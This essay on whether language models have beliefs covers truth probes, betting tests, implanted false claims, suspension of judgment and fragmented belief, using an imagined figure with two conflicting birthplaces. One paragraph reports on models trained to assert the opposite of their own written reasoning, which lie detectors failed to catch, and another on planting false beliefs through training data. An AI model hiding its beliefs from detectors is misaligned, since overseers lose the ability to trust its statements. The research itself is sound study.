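Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, recommend looking inside the network, partly because the usual ways of eliciting beliefs from people don't work well on language models. An economist can pay people for accurate forecasts, but a language model can't receive the money and may not be motivated by it.

The usual instrument is a truth probe. An investigator runs many sentences, each labelled true or false, through a model, and records the numbers it computes at one layer for the last token. A small classifier then learns to predict the labels from those numbers without seeing the sentences. In a common form, it calculates

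P(true) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*w*·*x* + *b*))

where *x* is the recorded list of numbers, and *w* and *b* are values the classifier learns. If it also works on new sentences, the model's internal numbers carry information about truth, or about something that happened to accompany truth in the labelled sentences.

In earlier work, Levinstein and Herrmann found that early probes had probably detected something other than truth. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained probes on statements like "Paris is the capital of France", none of them negated. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after they gave the probes some training on other negated sentences. Another early method looked for coherence between a sentence and its negation, but many properties besides truth have that coherence, such as being what most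 Westerners believe. It would be easy to make a similar mistake with Marsh, because a probe that detected whether a claim was familiar from the training documents might mark both Leeds and York as true.

Herrmann and Levinstein therefore set four conditions for a belief-like representation, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

| Condition | General requirement | Requirement in Marsh's case |
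|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The probe's readings are mostly correct on settled facts that the model should know | The probe works on well-known birthplaces before anyone applies it to hers |
| Coherence | Readings agree across rewordings, reverse under negation, and extend to combined sentences | "Born in York" and "hails from York" get the same reading, and Leeds gets the opposite one |
| Uniformity | One way of decoding works across different subjects | The probe that reads her birthplace also reads facts about rivers or chemistry |
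| Use | The model relies on the representation to produce its output | Altering it changes the model's answers to various questions that depend on her birthplace |

A model that stores both claims could do well on accuracy and uniformity but fail on coherence for this one fact. If the probe's reading for York changed with the phrase, though, the probe itself might be at fault. An investigator could check by testing it on invented people whose birthplaces the training documents agreed on. If the readings changed only for people like Marsh, whose birthplaces the documents disagreed on, the instability would more likely be in the model.

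That check matters because later probes have a mixed record with rewording. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested probes on statements that kept their meaning but became less and less like pretraining text, and concluded that the probes relied on superficial resemblance. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), probes scored at least 0.9997 on questions in their original wording, where 0.5 is chance, but only 0.52 to 0.59 on reworded questions. Replacing individual words lowered scores about as much as restructuring the sentence. The models in that study had just been trained on wrong answers, so ordinary models may behave differently.

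*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a much better score, 0.926, for reworded answers to new questions. But the rewording only added openings such as "To be precise" to unchanged answers, which is a much easier test than replacing "born in" with "hails from". *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (2024) also found that several methods of estimating a model's confidence were robust to paraphrase. Its scores are averages over whole datasets, though, so they could hide changes in the readings for individual facts.

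Detecting a model's beliefs is even harder when the model has learned to hide them. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to state the opposite of what their written reasoning showed. Detectors based on internal activity performed much worse on these models than on models that were only prompted to lie. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

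### Do stated beliefs guide decisions?

On most accounts of belief, a belief should affect behaviour beyond answers to direct questions. To test this, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, measured the probabilities that seven models gave to future events, using questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They then showed the models the market's odds and asked them to bet in line with their beliefs. No model bet on the side its estimate favoured more than 79% of the time, and several strong ones, including the GPT models, often did so less than half the time.

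If a model put an event at 70% and the market put it at 50%, the model could reasonably treat the market's odds as new information, move partway towards them, and still have a reason to bet that the event would happen. The bets were also fairly stable, even though they didn't match what the models' stated probabilities would predict. The models mostly chose the same side whether the researchers told them to maximise their winnings or the logarithm of their wealth.

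*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found a similar gap. Models gave useful estimates of their confidence but kept answering when a high penalty for errors made it wiser to decline. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question, state their confidence, and then decide whether to commit to the answer. Their stated confidence predicted whether they would commit to an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

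Other results suggest that some newer models act more in line with their confidence. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), Qwen 3 Max Thinking placed large bets on easy predictions and tiny ones when it was unsure. In the best models in Smolin and Wilder's study, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses combined. Pal and colleagues tested nothing newer than Gemini 2.5, so the mismatches they found may no longer be typical of leading models.

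### Tests with implanted claims

Researchers can study a single claim more closely by implanting it in a model. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained small models on documents about thousands of false claims, with each document preceded by a label that stated its claim. They then put a new false claim in the label and observed how the model responded. They use "believes" to mean only that the model behaves as if it believes the claim.

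In several tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues, the researchers didn't ask for the claim directly. A downstream task might require a model to debug a program whose correct fix depends on the claim. Causal questions ask what follows from the claim, and estimation questions ask for a quantity that depends on it through several steps. The researchers counted a response only if it used the claim without citing the prompt as the source. On causal and estimation questions, the models used most kinds of new claim nearly as often as models trained on thousands of documents about a single claim, but they were more likely to abandon the claim when a user objected.

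Sutradhar and Roger also looked for words such as "false" and "wrong" in a readout from the middle layers. These words were prominent when the original model processed a false claim, but not when the trained model did. In one version, they rewarded models for acting on the claim without mentioning its source. They warn that this reward makes the behavioural results harder to trust, since it may have taught the model to pass the test without a deeper change.

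Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) show in *Knowingly Wrong* that different measures of belief can disagree widely. After training on wrong answers, a Qwen model with 27 billion weights answered open questions wrongly, but its multiple-choice probabilities still favoured the right answers. A truth probe became worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. In another experiment, they trained models on single false claims, either by instructing them to assert the claim or by describing a world in which it was true. All the models asserted the claim afterwards. According to the probe, though, most models trained on the descriptions represented the false claim as more true than the real fact, while those trained on the instructions tended to represent the real fact as more true.

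The implanted-claim tests could be particularly informative about Marsh, because each task can appear once with "born in" and once with "hails from". The table shows three invented models that give the same direct answers. Each cell lists the result for "born in" first.

| Task | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name her city of birth | Leeds / York | Leeds / York | Leeds / York |
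| Correct an error in her database entry | York / York | Leeds / York | Hull / Leeds |
| Decide whether she can enter a prize for natives of Leeds | No / No | Yes / No | No / Yes |
| Estimate the number of schools in her native city | Fits York / Fits York | Fits Leeds / Fits York | Fits neither |

The estimate is a useful test because Leeds has about four times as many people as York, so the figure a model gives can show which city it is relying on even if it doesn't name the city. Model A relies on York everywhere except in one direct answer, so a dispositionalist or an interpretationist could say that it believes the York claim. A representationalist would agree if the same internal signal underlay all those responses. In model B, each claim guides reasoning and decisions when the question uses the wording that elicits it. This is much better evidence of two beliefs than a pair of contradictory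 answers, and some philosophers describe such cases as divided belief. Model C's direct answers have no consistent connection with anything else it does, so there is little reason on any of the three accounts to say that it believes either claim.

Objecting to the model's answers could show which claim it holds more firmly, but the result would be harder to interpret. Pal and colleagues found that one Llama model was more likely to abandon its answers to factual questions the more confident it had been in them. If a model drops York when a user objects, it may have held the claim weakly, or it may give way to any objection.

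## Is the model suspending judgment?

A biographer who finds her subject's birthplace listed as Leeds in one record and York in another may decline to choose between them until she has seen the birth register. Philosophers call this suspension of judgment. Suspending judgment takes more than lacking a belief, so a model that has stored both claims and has no settled belief in either is not necessarily doing it.

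### Leaving a question open

Having no belief either way about a question is not enough to count as suspending judgment on it. Cavemen had no belief about whether the Large Hadron Collider would find the Higgs boson, but they had not suspended judgment on it. The philosopher Jane Friedman makes the same point in *Suspended Judgment* (2013) about questions people can understand. Before opening her paper, hardly any reader had a view on whether Friedman's mother was a juror in a bank robbery trial in late 1970, but those readers had not suspended judgment on that either.

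A person can consider a question, form no belief about the answer, and still not be suspending judgment. Friedman imagines a reader who starts to think about the trial, is interrupted, and forgets about it. She also imagines someone so afraid of spiders that he refuses to form any belief about their eyesight. He is avoiding the subject and has no stance on how well spiders see. Friedman concludes that suspending judgment requires a further attitude that represents the person's indecision. This might be the person's belief that they don't know the answer, or a separate kind of attitude.

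In *Suspension of judgment is a question-directed attitude* (2024), Friedman argues that suspending judgment is an attitude towards a question. Someone can suspend judgment about what the earth's core is made of without having heard of sulfur, so suspending judgment doesn't require an attitude towards every possible answer. She compares it to curiosity, which involves some interest in the answer even if the curious person never looks for it. She uses the term "null state" for someone who believes no answer and has not taken up the question.

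Matt McGrath objects that suspension doesn't need this interest. Someone deciding whether to fire an employee might wait for next week's evidence and make himself stop being curious until then, to avoid prejudging the case. Friedman replies that if he really lost all interest, he would be back in the null state. *Being neutral* instead distinguishes agnosticism from both inquiry and suspension, and counts only agnosticism as a genuine attitude of the same kind as belief.

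Friedman has also changed her mind about the interrupted reader. She now thinks suspension comes at the start of an inquiry, when a person has searched her memory, found no answer, and decided to treat the question as open. A model that immediately replies "Leeds" has skipped that step, even if its probabilities were evenly balanced. If it instead replies that it has two answers and then looks for a birth register, it has at least done something similar.

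### Suspension as a middling credence

On a rival view, suspension is just a middling credence, or degree of belief, between the high credence that counts as belief and the low one that counts as disbelief. In *A Higher-Order Credal Account of Suspension (and Other Doxastic Attitudes)*, Brössel and Eder point out that one attraction of such a view is that suspension would need no rules of its own, because the rules of probability already determine when a middling credence is rational.

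Suspending judgment can't require assigning a probability of exactly 0.5. Del Rio (2022), in *Suspending Belief in Credal Accounts*, describes a large lottery with one more winning ticket than losing ones. Each ticket's chance of winning is slightly over one half, but its owner should still suspend judgment about whether it will win.

Widening the band leads to the main objection, which Friedman raised and del Rio illustrates with an urn. We know only that the urn contains marbles, each red or blue. It seems reasonable to suspend judgment about whether the first marble drawn will be blue, whether the first ten will all be blue, and whether at least one of the ten will be. But if we have a credence of 0.5 that each marble drawn will be blue, and treat the draws as independent, our credence is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, that all ten will be blue and about 0.999 that at least one will be. With enough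 draws, these credences fall outside any band that stops short of 0 and 1.

The draws may not be independent for someone who knows so little, since each blue marble suggests that the urn contains many more, but this only makes the credence that all the draws are blue fall more slowly. If every proportion of blue marbles is equally likely and we put each marble back after drawing it, the credence that all ten are blue is 1/11, and it approaches 0 as the number of draws grows.

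If every credence strictly between 0 and 1 counts as suspension, belief requires complete certainty. Del Rio finds this implausible, because he believes it is 5:26 p.m. but wouldn't bet his life on it to win a penny.

Brössel and Eder try to rescue the idea by looking at how a person arrives at a credence. They suppose that she has several strategies for reasoning from her evidence, and trusts each to some degree. Her overall credence is the weighted average

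Cr(*p*) = *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*c*ₙ

where *c*ᵢ is the credence that strategy *i* recommends and *w*ᵢ is her trust in it. She strongly suspends judgment if every strategy she trusts recommends a middling credence, as with the toss of a fair coin. She weakly suspends if some recommend a high credence and others a low one. Their example is an unproved mathematical conjecture, which deserves a credence of either 0 or 1, though she can't tell which. Her overall credence may be one half in both cases, so the number alone doesn't show which kind of suspension she is in.

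### Three models that say Leeds half the time

Suppose three models have trained on conflicting documents about Ada Marsh. The *switching model* gives Leeds a 95% probability under half of all wordings of the question and York 95% under the rest. The *even model* gives each city 50% under every wording. The *reporting model* replies that sources disagree, and if a user insists on one city, it names each city half the time.

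An investigator who requires the model to name a city and averages over wordings gets the same figure, 0.5, for all three models. For the switching model, the calculation is ½ × 0.95 + ½ × 0.05 = 0.5. If the investigator asks the question twice in the same wording, the switching model's two answers agree with a probability of 0.95² + 0.05², or about 0.9, compared with 0.5 for the even model. If the investigator picks a new wording at random each time, the answers agree half the time in both models.

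Repeating the question can't distinguish the even model from the reporting model if both have to name a city. One prompt in *ConflictScore* (2026) has this limitation. It supplies documents and tells the model to watch for contradictions between them, but allows only the letter A or B as an answer. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) also requires a best guess with no sign of doubt, but then asks separately for the probability that the guess is wrong. The reporting model could at least express its uncertainty in that second answer.

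Other behaviour could reveal more. The table shows what each model should do if its probabilities work as credences and it tries to maximise its average winnings.

| Situation | Switching model | Even model | Reporting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right answer wins £1, a wrong one loses £2, and declining costs nothing | Names the city the wording favours | Declines | Declines and says that sources disagree |
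| Asked how sure it is of its best guess | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| Highest price for a ticket that pays £1 if she was born in Leeds | 95p or 5p, depending on the wording | 50p | 50p |
| Highest price to see the birth register before guessing for £1 | 5p | 50p | 50p |

The last row shows how much each model could gain from more evidence. Without the register, the switching model's guess is worth 95p by its own estimate, so certainty would add only 5p. The even model's guess is worth 50p, so certainty would add 50p. An investigator could also make the register available for free and see whether a model requests it without being prompted.

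In weak suspension, Brössel and Eder's thinker weighs all her strategies together. The switching model may look similar, with one strategy recommending Leeds and another York, but when the question contains "born in", the York claim has almost no effect on the model's answer. In each conversation, the model behaves as if it were nearly certain. The investigator calculates the average of one half from many separate conversations, and nothing in the model needs to calculate it or act on it.

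### Is an even split a credence?

The predictions for the even model assume that its 50% is a credence, which is natural if credences are whatever guides a thinker's guesses. A person with a credence of one half in Leeds would also name Leeds about half the time if she repeatedly had to choose at random. The model's split is also reasonable, because a well-trained model matches the frequencies in its documents, and those frequencies are evidence about where Marsh was born.

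However, the probability is primarily a prediction about text. A historian who has seen the register and knows that Marsh was born in York could still predict that the next document about Marsh is as likely to say Leeds as York. The historian's credence that the document will say Leeds would be 50%, while their credence that Marsh was born there would be close to 0. Training rewards a model for predicting the text whether or not it has anything like a credence about Marsh's birthplace, so it could give each answer half the time without having one.

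An investigator could test which description fits by supplying new evidence. Suppose the prompt includes a letter that would be four times as likely to exist if Marsh was born in York as if she was born in Leeds. Even odds then become four to one, so a credence of 0.5 in York should rise to 0.8. The model's price for a ticket on York should rise to 80p, and the model should become more likely to answer. If the model is only disposed to produce either sentence, it might ignore the letter, or repeat whichever city the letter mentions without changing its bets.

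I think the even split counts as a credence only if it guides the model's other behaviour in this way. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest this is possible for capable models, although their models had the evidence in the prompt. If the split did guide the model's behaviour, a defender of the middling-credence view could say that the model suspends judgment. Friedman would still want some sign that the model treats Marsh's birthplace as an open question.

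### Do models recognise what they don't know?

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these studies of declining to answer. It tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some questions had false premises, for example, or left out information needed to answer them. A response counted as abstention if it avoided a direct answer by admitting ignorance, adding caveats or pointing out the problem. A small Llama model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

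The abstention rate ranged from nearly 100% on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a medical dataset. Larger Llama models abstained barely more reliably than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they came from. The reasoning-trained models often gave a definite final answer after expressing uncertainty in their written reasoning. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may do better.

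Models did best on questions that have no agreed answer, the category closest to a disputed birthplace. This is only limited evidence that they would suspend judgment about Marsh's birthplace, because a model can learn that nobody knows the answer to a famous question from documents that state this. If half the documents about Marsh confidently give the birthplace as Leeds and half confidently give it as York, the model has to detect the disagreement without any document describing it.

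Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the failures to a fundamental inability to reason about uncertainty, but their own observation about the reasoning models suggests that these models register the uncertainty and don't act on it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reaches that conclusion, finding that reasoning models have an internal understanding of whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain.

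*The SMeL Test* found something similar with sources in the prompt. It instructed models to disregard untrustworthy sources and to answer "I don't know" if they had no reliable information. Every model failed more than 35% of the time, and most repeated the untrustworthy claim nearly every time. They did much better when a good source contradicted a bad one, which suggests that they could tell the two apart but had trouble not repeating what they had just read.

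Expressions of doubt can still be informative when models produce them. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) studied answers that separate what a model recalls from what the supplied documents say, and sorted the recalled claims by how the model hedged them:

| Expression | Qwen, share correct | Llama, share correct |
|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 79.9% | 70.9% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 41.7% | 51.2% |
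| "Not sure", "possibly" | 28.3% | 30.0% |
| No such expression | 58.7% | 61.1% |

In both models, answers that expressed less confidence were less accurate. But 67% of Qwen's answers and 29% of Llama's didn't express any level of confidence, so readers often couldn't use it to judge whether an answer was likely to be right.

### Is a refusal more than a style?

Models also learn hedges as part of the style of their training text. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) tested small models trained only to predict text, sampling 30 responses to each prompt. GPT-2 Medium expressed uncertainty in 4.0% of responses on familiar subjects and 3.7% on unfamiliar ones, a difference that could easily be chance. A model trained on classical Chinese hedged more on familiar subjects (8.3%) than on unfamiliar ones (3.5%), apparently because its training texts used stock hedging phrases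 for the familiar ones. Japanese models trained on Wikipedia hardly ever hedged. The paper concludes that learning to predict text doesn't by itself lead a model to express what it does and doesn't know. That is a lot to infer from models this small, but the results do show that a model can hedge at a rate unrelated to what it knows.

Post-training can teach a model to say "sources disagree", and that too could become a stock phrase. It is more specific than "I'm not sure" because it gives a reason for the doubt. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) proposes a way to test such reasons in automated fact-checking. The investigator inserts a word into the input and measures how much the model's uncertainty changes. Faithful explanations should mention the inserted word more often when it changed the uncertainty more.

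For claims stored in the weights, researchers would have to change the training documents instead. They could train a second copy of the reporting model without the documents that give Leeds as Marsh's birthplace. If the copy still said that sources disagree about the birthplace, the original model's statement would be weak evidence that it had stored conflicting claims.

Researchers could also test whether the model's responses about conflicting sources transfer to new questions. Suppose post-training teaches a model to respond that sources disagree about the birthplaces of 500 invented people whose documents conflict, and to answer normally about 500 others whose documents agree. The researchers then ask about people who appeared in the original documents but not in post-training. If the model has only learned a style, it might respond that sources disagree about every obscure person's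 birthplace, or do so after "born in" but give an answer after "hails from". If it has learned to detect conflict, it should respond that sources disagree under both wordings when the documents conflict, give the birthplace when they agree, and respond "I don't know" about people who appear in none of its training documents. It should do the same for questions about employers and universities.

Successful transfer would show that the refusal, unlike a fixed habit, depends on the state of the model's own information. This might be enough on an account that identifies suspending judgment with recognising that one can't yet tell. Friedman's account also requires an interest in the answer, so the researchers should give the model access to the birth register. If the model consults the register and then answers York, it has treated the question as open. If it reads the entry giving York as the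 birthplace and still replies that sources disagree, the refusal is probably only a habit.

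## Is the model's store of information fragmented?

The switching model assigns nearly all of the probability to Leeds under half of the wordings and to York under the rest. Assuming that it believes Leeds, or that it believes York, predicts at most half of its answers, but it isn't suspending judgment either. Some philosophers think people can be in a similar condition, which they call fragmentation. On this view, the information in one mind is divided into parts, each consistent, and different parts guide behaviour in different circumstances.

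### Contradictory beliefs without chaos

The standard example comes from the philosopher David Lewis's *Logic for Equivocators* (1982). Lewis used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant within 20 degrees. But a street within 20 degrees of east–west and a railway within 20 degrees of north–south must be at least 50 degrees apart, so his three beliefs couldn't all be true.

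In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose someone accepts both that Ada Marsh was born in Leeds and that she wasn't. If she was born in Leeds, then either she was born in Leeds or the moon is made of cheese, because an "either–or" statement is true if one part is true. But she wasn't born in Leeds, so the moon must be made of cheese. People with contradictory beliefs don't reason like this, and a theory of belief should explain why.

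Some logicians block the argument by weakening the rules of inference. Lewis mentions Nuel Belnap, who had discussed how to contain contradictions in the data bank of a computer that answers questions. Lewis instead limits which beliefs can be used together as premises. He suggests that his beliefs formed two overlapping fragments. Both included the belief that the street and the railway were parallel, but only the first included his belief about the street's direction, and only the second included his belief about the railway's. Each fragment was consistent, and he never reasoned from both together.

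On this account, a person believes a claim if at least one fragment contains or implies it. Lewis therefore believed each of the three claims but not their conjunction, which didn't follow from either fragment alone. When he combined the fragments, he concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly from northeast to southwest.

By the same rule, a model with a Leeds fragment and a York fragment has the information that Marsh was born in Leeds and the information that she was born in York, but not the information that she was born in both. Lewis also accepts a stricter rule, which counts only what is true according to every fragment. By that rule, the model has no information about which of the two cities she was born in, but it has the information that she was born in Yorkshire.

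Robert Stalnaker reached a similar position from his own account of belief. He represents a belief state as the set of possible worlds, or complete ways things could be, that a person hasn't ruled out. The person believes whatever is true in all of those worlds. Marsh has only one birthplace in any possible world, so someone who believed both claims in a single state would have ruled out every world. Every claim would then be trivially true in all the remaining worlds, because there are none, and the person would believe everything. Stalnaker avoids this by allowing a person to be in several belief states at once.

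In *Fragmented Models of Belief* (2021), Andy Egan retells one of Stalnaker's examples. A chess player plays expertly in his common room while giving his classmates sincere but terrible advice about their own games. One belief state guides his moves while another guides his advice.

### From a map to an access table

Many theories of belief treat a person's beliefs as a single map that guides everything they do. Egan instead compares them to an atlas, from which a person uses different maps on different occasions. In Egan's version of the story, Lewis would confidently point one way for north when he was on Nassau Street and another way when he was on the train. A single map with contradictions on it wouldn't explain this, because Lewis didn't act like someone who thought Princeton had an impossible shape.

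An atlas alone doesn't show when a person uses each map. Someone who used Lewis's maps the other way round would have the same atlas but behave differently. In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) therefore propose access tables, which list the information immediately available to a person under each elicitation condition. An elicitation condition is a situation where the person must choose what to do or say, such as answering a particular question.

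One of their examples is a man called Jack, whose neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. If someone asks Jack how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she's the person in 23-H, but if someone asks him who lives in 23-H, he can't remember. His access table has the information in the row for the first question but not in the row for the second. Language models can show the same pattern, as one did with the Maradona brothers.

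In another example, the rows conflict. A witness to a crime confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups, but confidently describes a fat man without a beard to a police artist. If she were suspending judgment about the beard, we would expect her to hesitate, but she doesn't. An access table distinguishes her from a second witness who picks beardless men and describes a bearded one. Saying that she believes both claims is incomplete because it would be equally true of the second witness.

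Here is a table for a model that has trained on conflicting documents about Ada Marsh:

| Elicitation condition | Information available |
|---|---|
| "Where was Ada Marsh born?" | She was born in Leeds |
| "In which city was Ada Marsh born?" | She was born in Leeds |
| "Which city does Ada Marsh come from by birth?" | She was born in York |
| "Which city does Ada Marsh hail from?" | She was born in York |
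| Name her county of birth | She was born in Yorkshire |
| Order a copy of her birth certificate | She was born in York |

The model can access the county whichever city it relies on, just as Lewis thought the street and the railway were parallel wherever he was. To predict an action, we also need to know the model's goal. If the goal is to get the right certificate, we can predict from the last row that the model will write to the register office in York.

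The rows can also contain degrees of belief. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021), Elga and Rayo represent one state of mind by a family of credence functions, each for a different choice condition. The switching model would have a credence of 0.95 in Leeds in one row and 0.05 in another, and would use the credence in the relevant row for each decision.

Each claim appears in at least one row of the access table, but Elga and Rayo reject the inference that the model therefore believes both. They would attribute a belief only if the whole table predicted enough of the behaviour that people regard as typical of someone with that belief. An access table can therefore describe what information a model has without settling whether the model believes any of it.

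Fragmentation is not always a failing. If the evidence supports York, a model that answers York under half of the wordings may be better than one that consistently answers Leeds. Egan argues that a thinker who forms beliefs unreliably can benefit from keeping suspect beliefs separate from the others, because they then guide less behaviour and lead to fewer further mistakes.

### When does the table explain anything?

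The table about Marsh only lists six responses. It would explain more if a few general conditions could replace the rows, for example if the model answered Leeds to every question with "born" and York to every question with "come from" or "hail from". Each fragment would then have to be consistent, support inference and predict new cases.

Consistency requires related answers to fit together. If the model answers "Leeds" when asked where Marsh was born, it should also say yes when asked whether Marsh was born in the same city as someone else born in Leeds. No published study seems to have tested this with rival claims about the same person. Pham and colleagues removed the attention heads behind one claim, but they tested only the disputed detail, such as a university, and not whether other answers changed with it.

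The model could also avoid contradicting itself by treating the documents as about two different women called Ada Marsh. Philosophers use the term "mental file" for the information a thinker keeps together about one individual. *Belief Fragments and Mental Files* argues that files and fragments have distinct but complementary roles in explaining behaviour. A model with a file for each woman would have no contradiction to keep in separate fragments. An investigator could ask the model whether the Ada Marsh who was born in Leeds is the same person as the one who hails from York, or avoid the problem by giving her the same date of birth and profession in every document.

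To test inference, an investigator could ask which river runs through the city where Marsh was born, and which runs through the city she hails from. A model that reasons from each claim should answer the first question with the Aire, which runs through Leeds, and the second with the Ouse, which runs through York. The models in Slocum and colleagues' and Sutradhar and Roger's studies could reason from a single false claim, but neither study tested whether a model could reason from each of two conflicting claims about the same person, depending on the question's wording.

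Predicting new cases is the hardest requirement to meet by accident. If an investigator tries 100 wordings and gives each its own row, the table can fit any of the 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible patterns of Leeds and York, but it predicts nothing about the next wording. Suppose the investigator instead allows only two rows, one for questions that contain a particular word and one for questions that don't. With 1,000 candidate words and two ways of assigning the cities, there are at most 2,000 possible rules. If each answer were a coin toss, the chance that any of these rules would fit 50 wordings perfectly would be less than one in 500 billion. A rule that fitted 50 wordings and then correctly predicted the answers to 50 new ones would reflect a real pattern.

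Published paraphrase tests don't seem to include this kind of prediction for conflicting facts. The closest result is from Tong and colleagues, who correctly predicted which answers a change in the training texts would favour, but the facts they used didn't contradict one another.

### Is a fragment more than a redescription?

Aaron Norby argues in *Against fragmentation* that any explanation in terms of fragments is at best trivial. He imagines a man called Magellan, whose beliefs about two streets conflict much as Lewis's did. A fragmentationist would predict that when one of Magellan's fragments is active, he will act as if its claims are true. But calling a fragment active just means that it guides his behaviour, and part of what that means is that he is disposed to act as if its claims are true. The prediction therefore amounts to saying that when Magellan is disposed to act as if the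 streets are parallel, he is disposed to act as if they are parallel.

A psychologist could replace "active" with the conditions that affect recall, such as how recently Magellan last remembered something, how often he has rehearsed it, and which reminders are around him. Norby thinks this would make fragments unnecessary, because the conditions alone would predict what Magellan recalls. The same objection applies to Marsh. If the word frequencies in the training documents already predict that "born" will lead to the answer "Leeds", it isn't clear what a Leeds fragment adds.

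I think the best reply is that a fragment would connect several claims. The frequency of Leeds after "born in" can explain why the model names that city, but it doesn't by itself explain why the model also names the Aire or accepts that Marsh can enter a prize for natives of Leeds. A fragment is a useful way to describe what these responses have in common if they change together, but Norby is right that it adds nothing if only the name of the city changes.

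Norby also doubts that fragments match any real division in human memory. A picture of an octopus can remind someone of facts about octopuses without reminding them of facts about spiders, although one memory system seems to handle both. If the person's beliefs about octopuses and spiders conflicted, a fragmentationist would have to put them in different fragments, even though both belong to that one system. Even the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who finds fragmentation more promising than some alternatives, calls the idea that people store information in different fragments a crude simplification.

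Fragmentationists have responded to this kind of worry in two ways. Elga and Rayo compare an access table to a credence, which can describe how someone bets on rain without implying that a number is written in that person's head. They don't claim that the table's rows correspond to parts of the brain, and creatures with very different internal structures could have the same table. To keep the theory from fitting any behaviour at all, they require the rows to be detailed enough to cover as much of the subject's rational behaviour as possible, but general enough to describe it systematically. They don't give a formula for balancing these aims.

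In *The Fragmentation of Belief* (2021), Bendaña and Mandelbaum treat fragments as real data structures that a mind can access independently. They propose that a contradiction within one fragment triggers a correction, but a contradiction between fragments need not. They also propose that people normally revise one fragment at a time and may store copies of the same belief in several fragments.

Some of Bendaña and Mandelbaum's evidence comes from conditioning experiments. A dog learns in one room that a bell means food. In another room, the experimenter rings the bell without giving food until the dog stops salivating at the sound. Back in the first room, the dog salivates at the bell again. The old response has returned in this way even after 160 trials of unlearning. Bendaña and Mandelbaum propose that the training in the second room changed one stored association but left another intact,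 and that the first room reactivated the intact one.

The edited models that Xie and colleagues studied behaved similarly when a prefix led them to name the old president again, although the prefix itself may have been partly responsible. However, a language model's weights change only when someone trains or edits it, so it can't correct them during an ordinary conversation. Any automatic correction of the kind Bendaña and Mandelbaum describe would have to happen during training.

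Bendaña and Mandelbaum admit that they don't know how to tell a badly organised store of information from a poor method of searching it. The problem is easier to investigate in a language model than in a brain. An experimenter could use "Where was Ada Marsh born?" to find the attention heads that support the answer "Leeds", then remove them and ask about the river and the prize. If the answers to "born" questions all changed while the answers to "hails from" questions stayed the same, the experimenter would have identified the Leeds fragment independently of the responses it was meant to explain. The result still wouldn't show whether the model stores the two claims separately or only retrieves them separately.

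Norby also objects that a weak version of fragmentation counts going along with a claim as believing it. If a friend says that a man with a gold tooth stole his hat, you might talk about "the man with the gold tooth" to keep the conversation moving, even if you know the tooth isn't gold. You are then acting as if the claim is true in one limited situation, which is all that the weak version requires for belief. Elga and Rayo's broader requirement avoids this result, because one conversation is only a small part of the behaviour they would expect from someone who believed the tooth was gold. Under their requirement, a model that answers "Leeds" to one wording of a question and never relies on that answer again wouldn't count as believing it either.

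Norby's objections don't show that beliefs form a single map. He admits that the ordinary view, on which people act as if their beliefs were true, seems unable to explain the Magellan case.

### Contradictory beliefs in people

Lewis's report about Princeton is one philosopher's memory of his own beliefs. In *Do Whales Have Hair?*, Sommer and Lombrozo looked for contradictions like his experimentally. They consider their two studies the first systematic demonstration that people hold inconsistent beliefs at the same time.

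In the first study, 500 adults in the United States each answered one of four sets of three related questions. One set asked whether whales have hair, whether whales are mammals, and whether all mammals have hair. In that order, people answer the question about whales' hair before the other two remind them of the relevant facts, and in the reverse order they answer it afterwards. Across the four sets, 20.5% of participants contradicted themselves when the reminders came last, compared with 8% when they came first. These figures are conservative because the researchers counted anyone who answered "I don't know" to any question as consistent.

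Participants then saw all their answers together and could change them. Those who had contradicted themselves were much more likely to make a change. Of all the participants who changed an answer, about 70% changed one that was responsible for a contradiction.

The second study, with 274 participants, tested whether people contradicted themselves only because they had changed their interpretation of a question. For comparison, Sommer and Lombrozo included ambiguous questions designed to cause such a change. For example, people might say that all ducks lay eggs and then that male ducks don't, because they had first thought of ducks as a species. Among those who contradicted themselves on the ambiguous questions, 8% blamed their answers and 87% blamed their interpretation. On questions like those in the first study, 42% blamed their answers and 56% their interpretation. By the strictest measure,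 8% of all participants contradicted themselves, wanted to revise their answers and accepted that those answers had been wrong.

Sommer and Lombrozo doubt that fragmentation explains these results. If a fragment covers a topic, all three questions about whales should fall within the same fragment, and the contradiction should already have disappeared. If each statement is its own fragment, the idea explains nothing. They suggest instead that contradictions are normal, because nobody could check every belief against every other. People correct the contradictions they notice when the relevant beliefs come to mind together.

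Some of these participants may not have had contradictory beliefs before the study began. Someone who has never thought about whether whales have hair might picture a whale, see no hair and answer no, making a new judgment rather than reporting a stored belief. A model's answer about Marsh might likewise be a guess.

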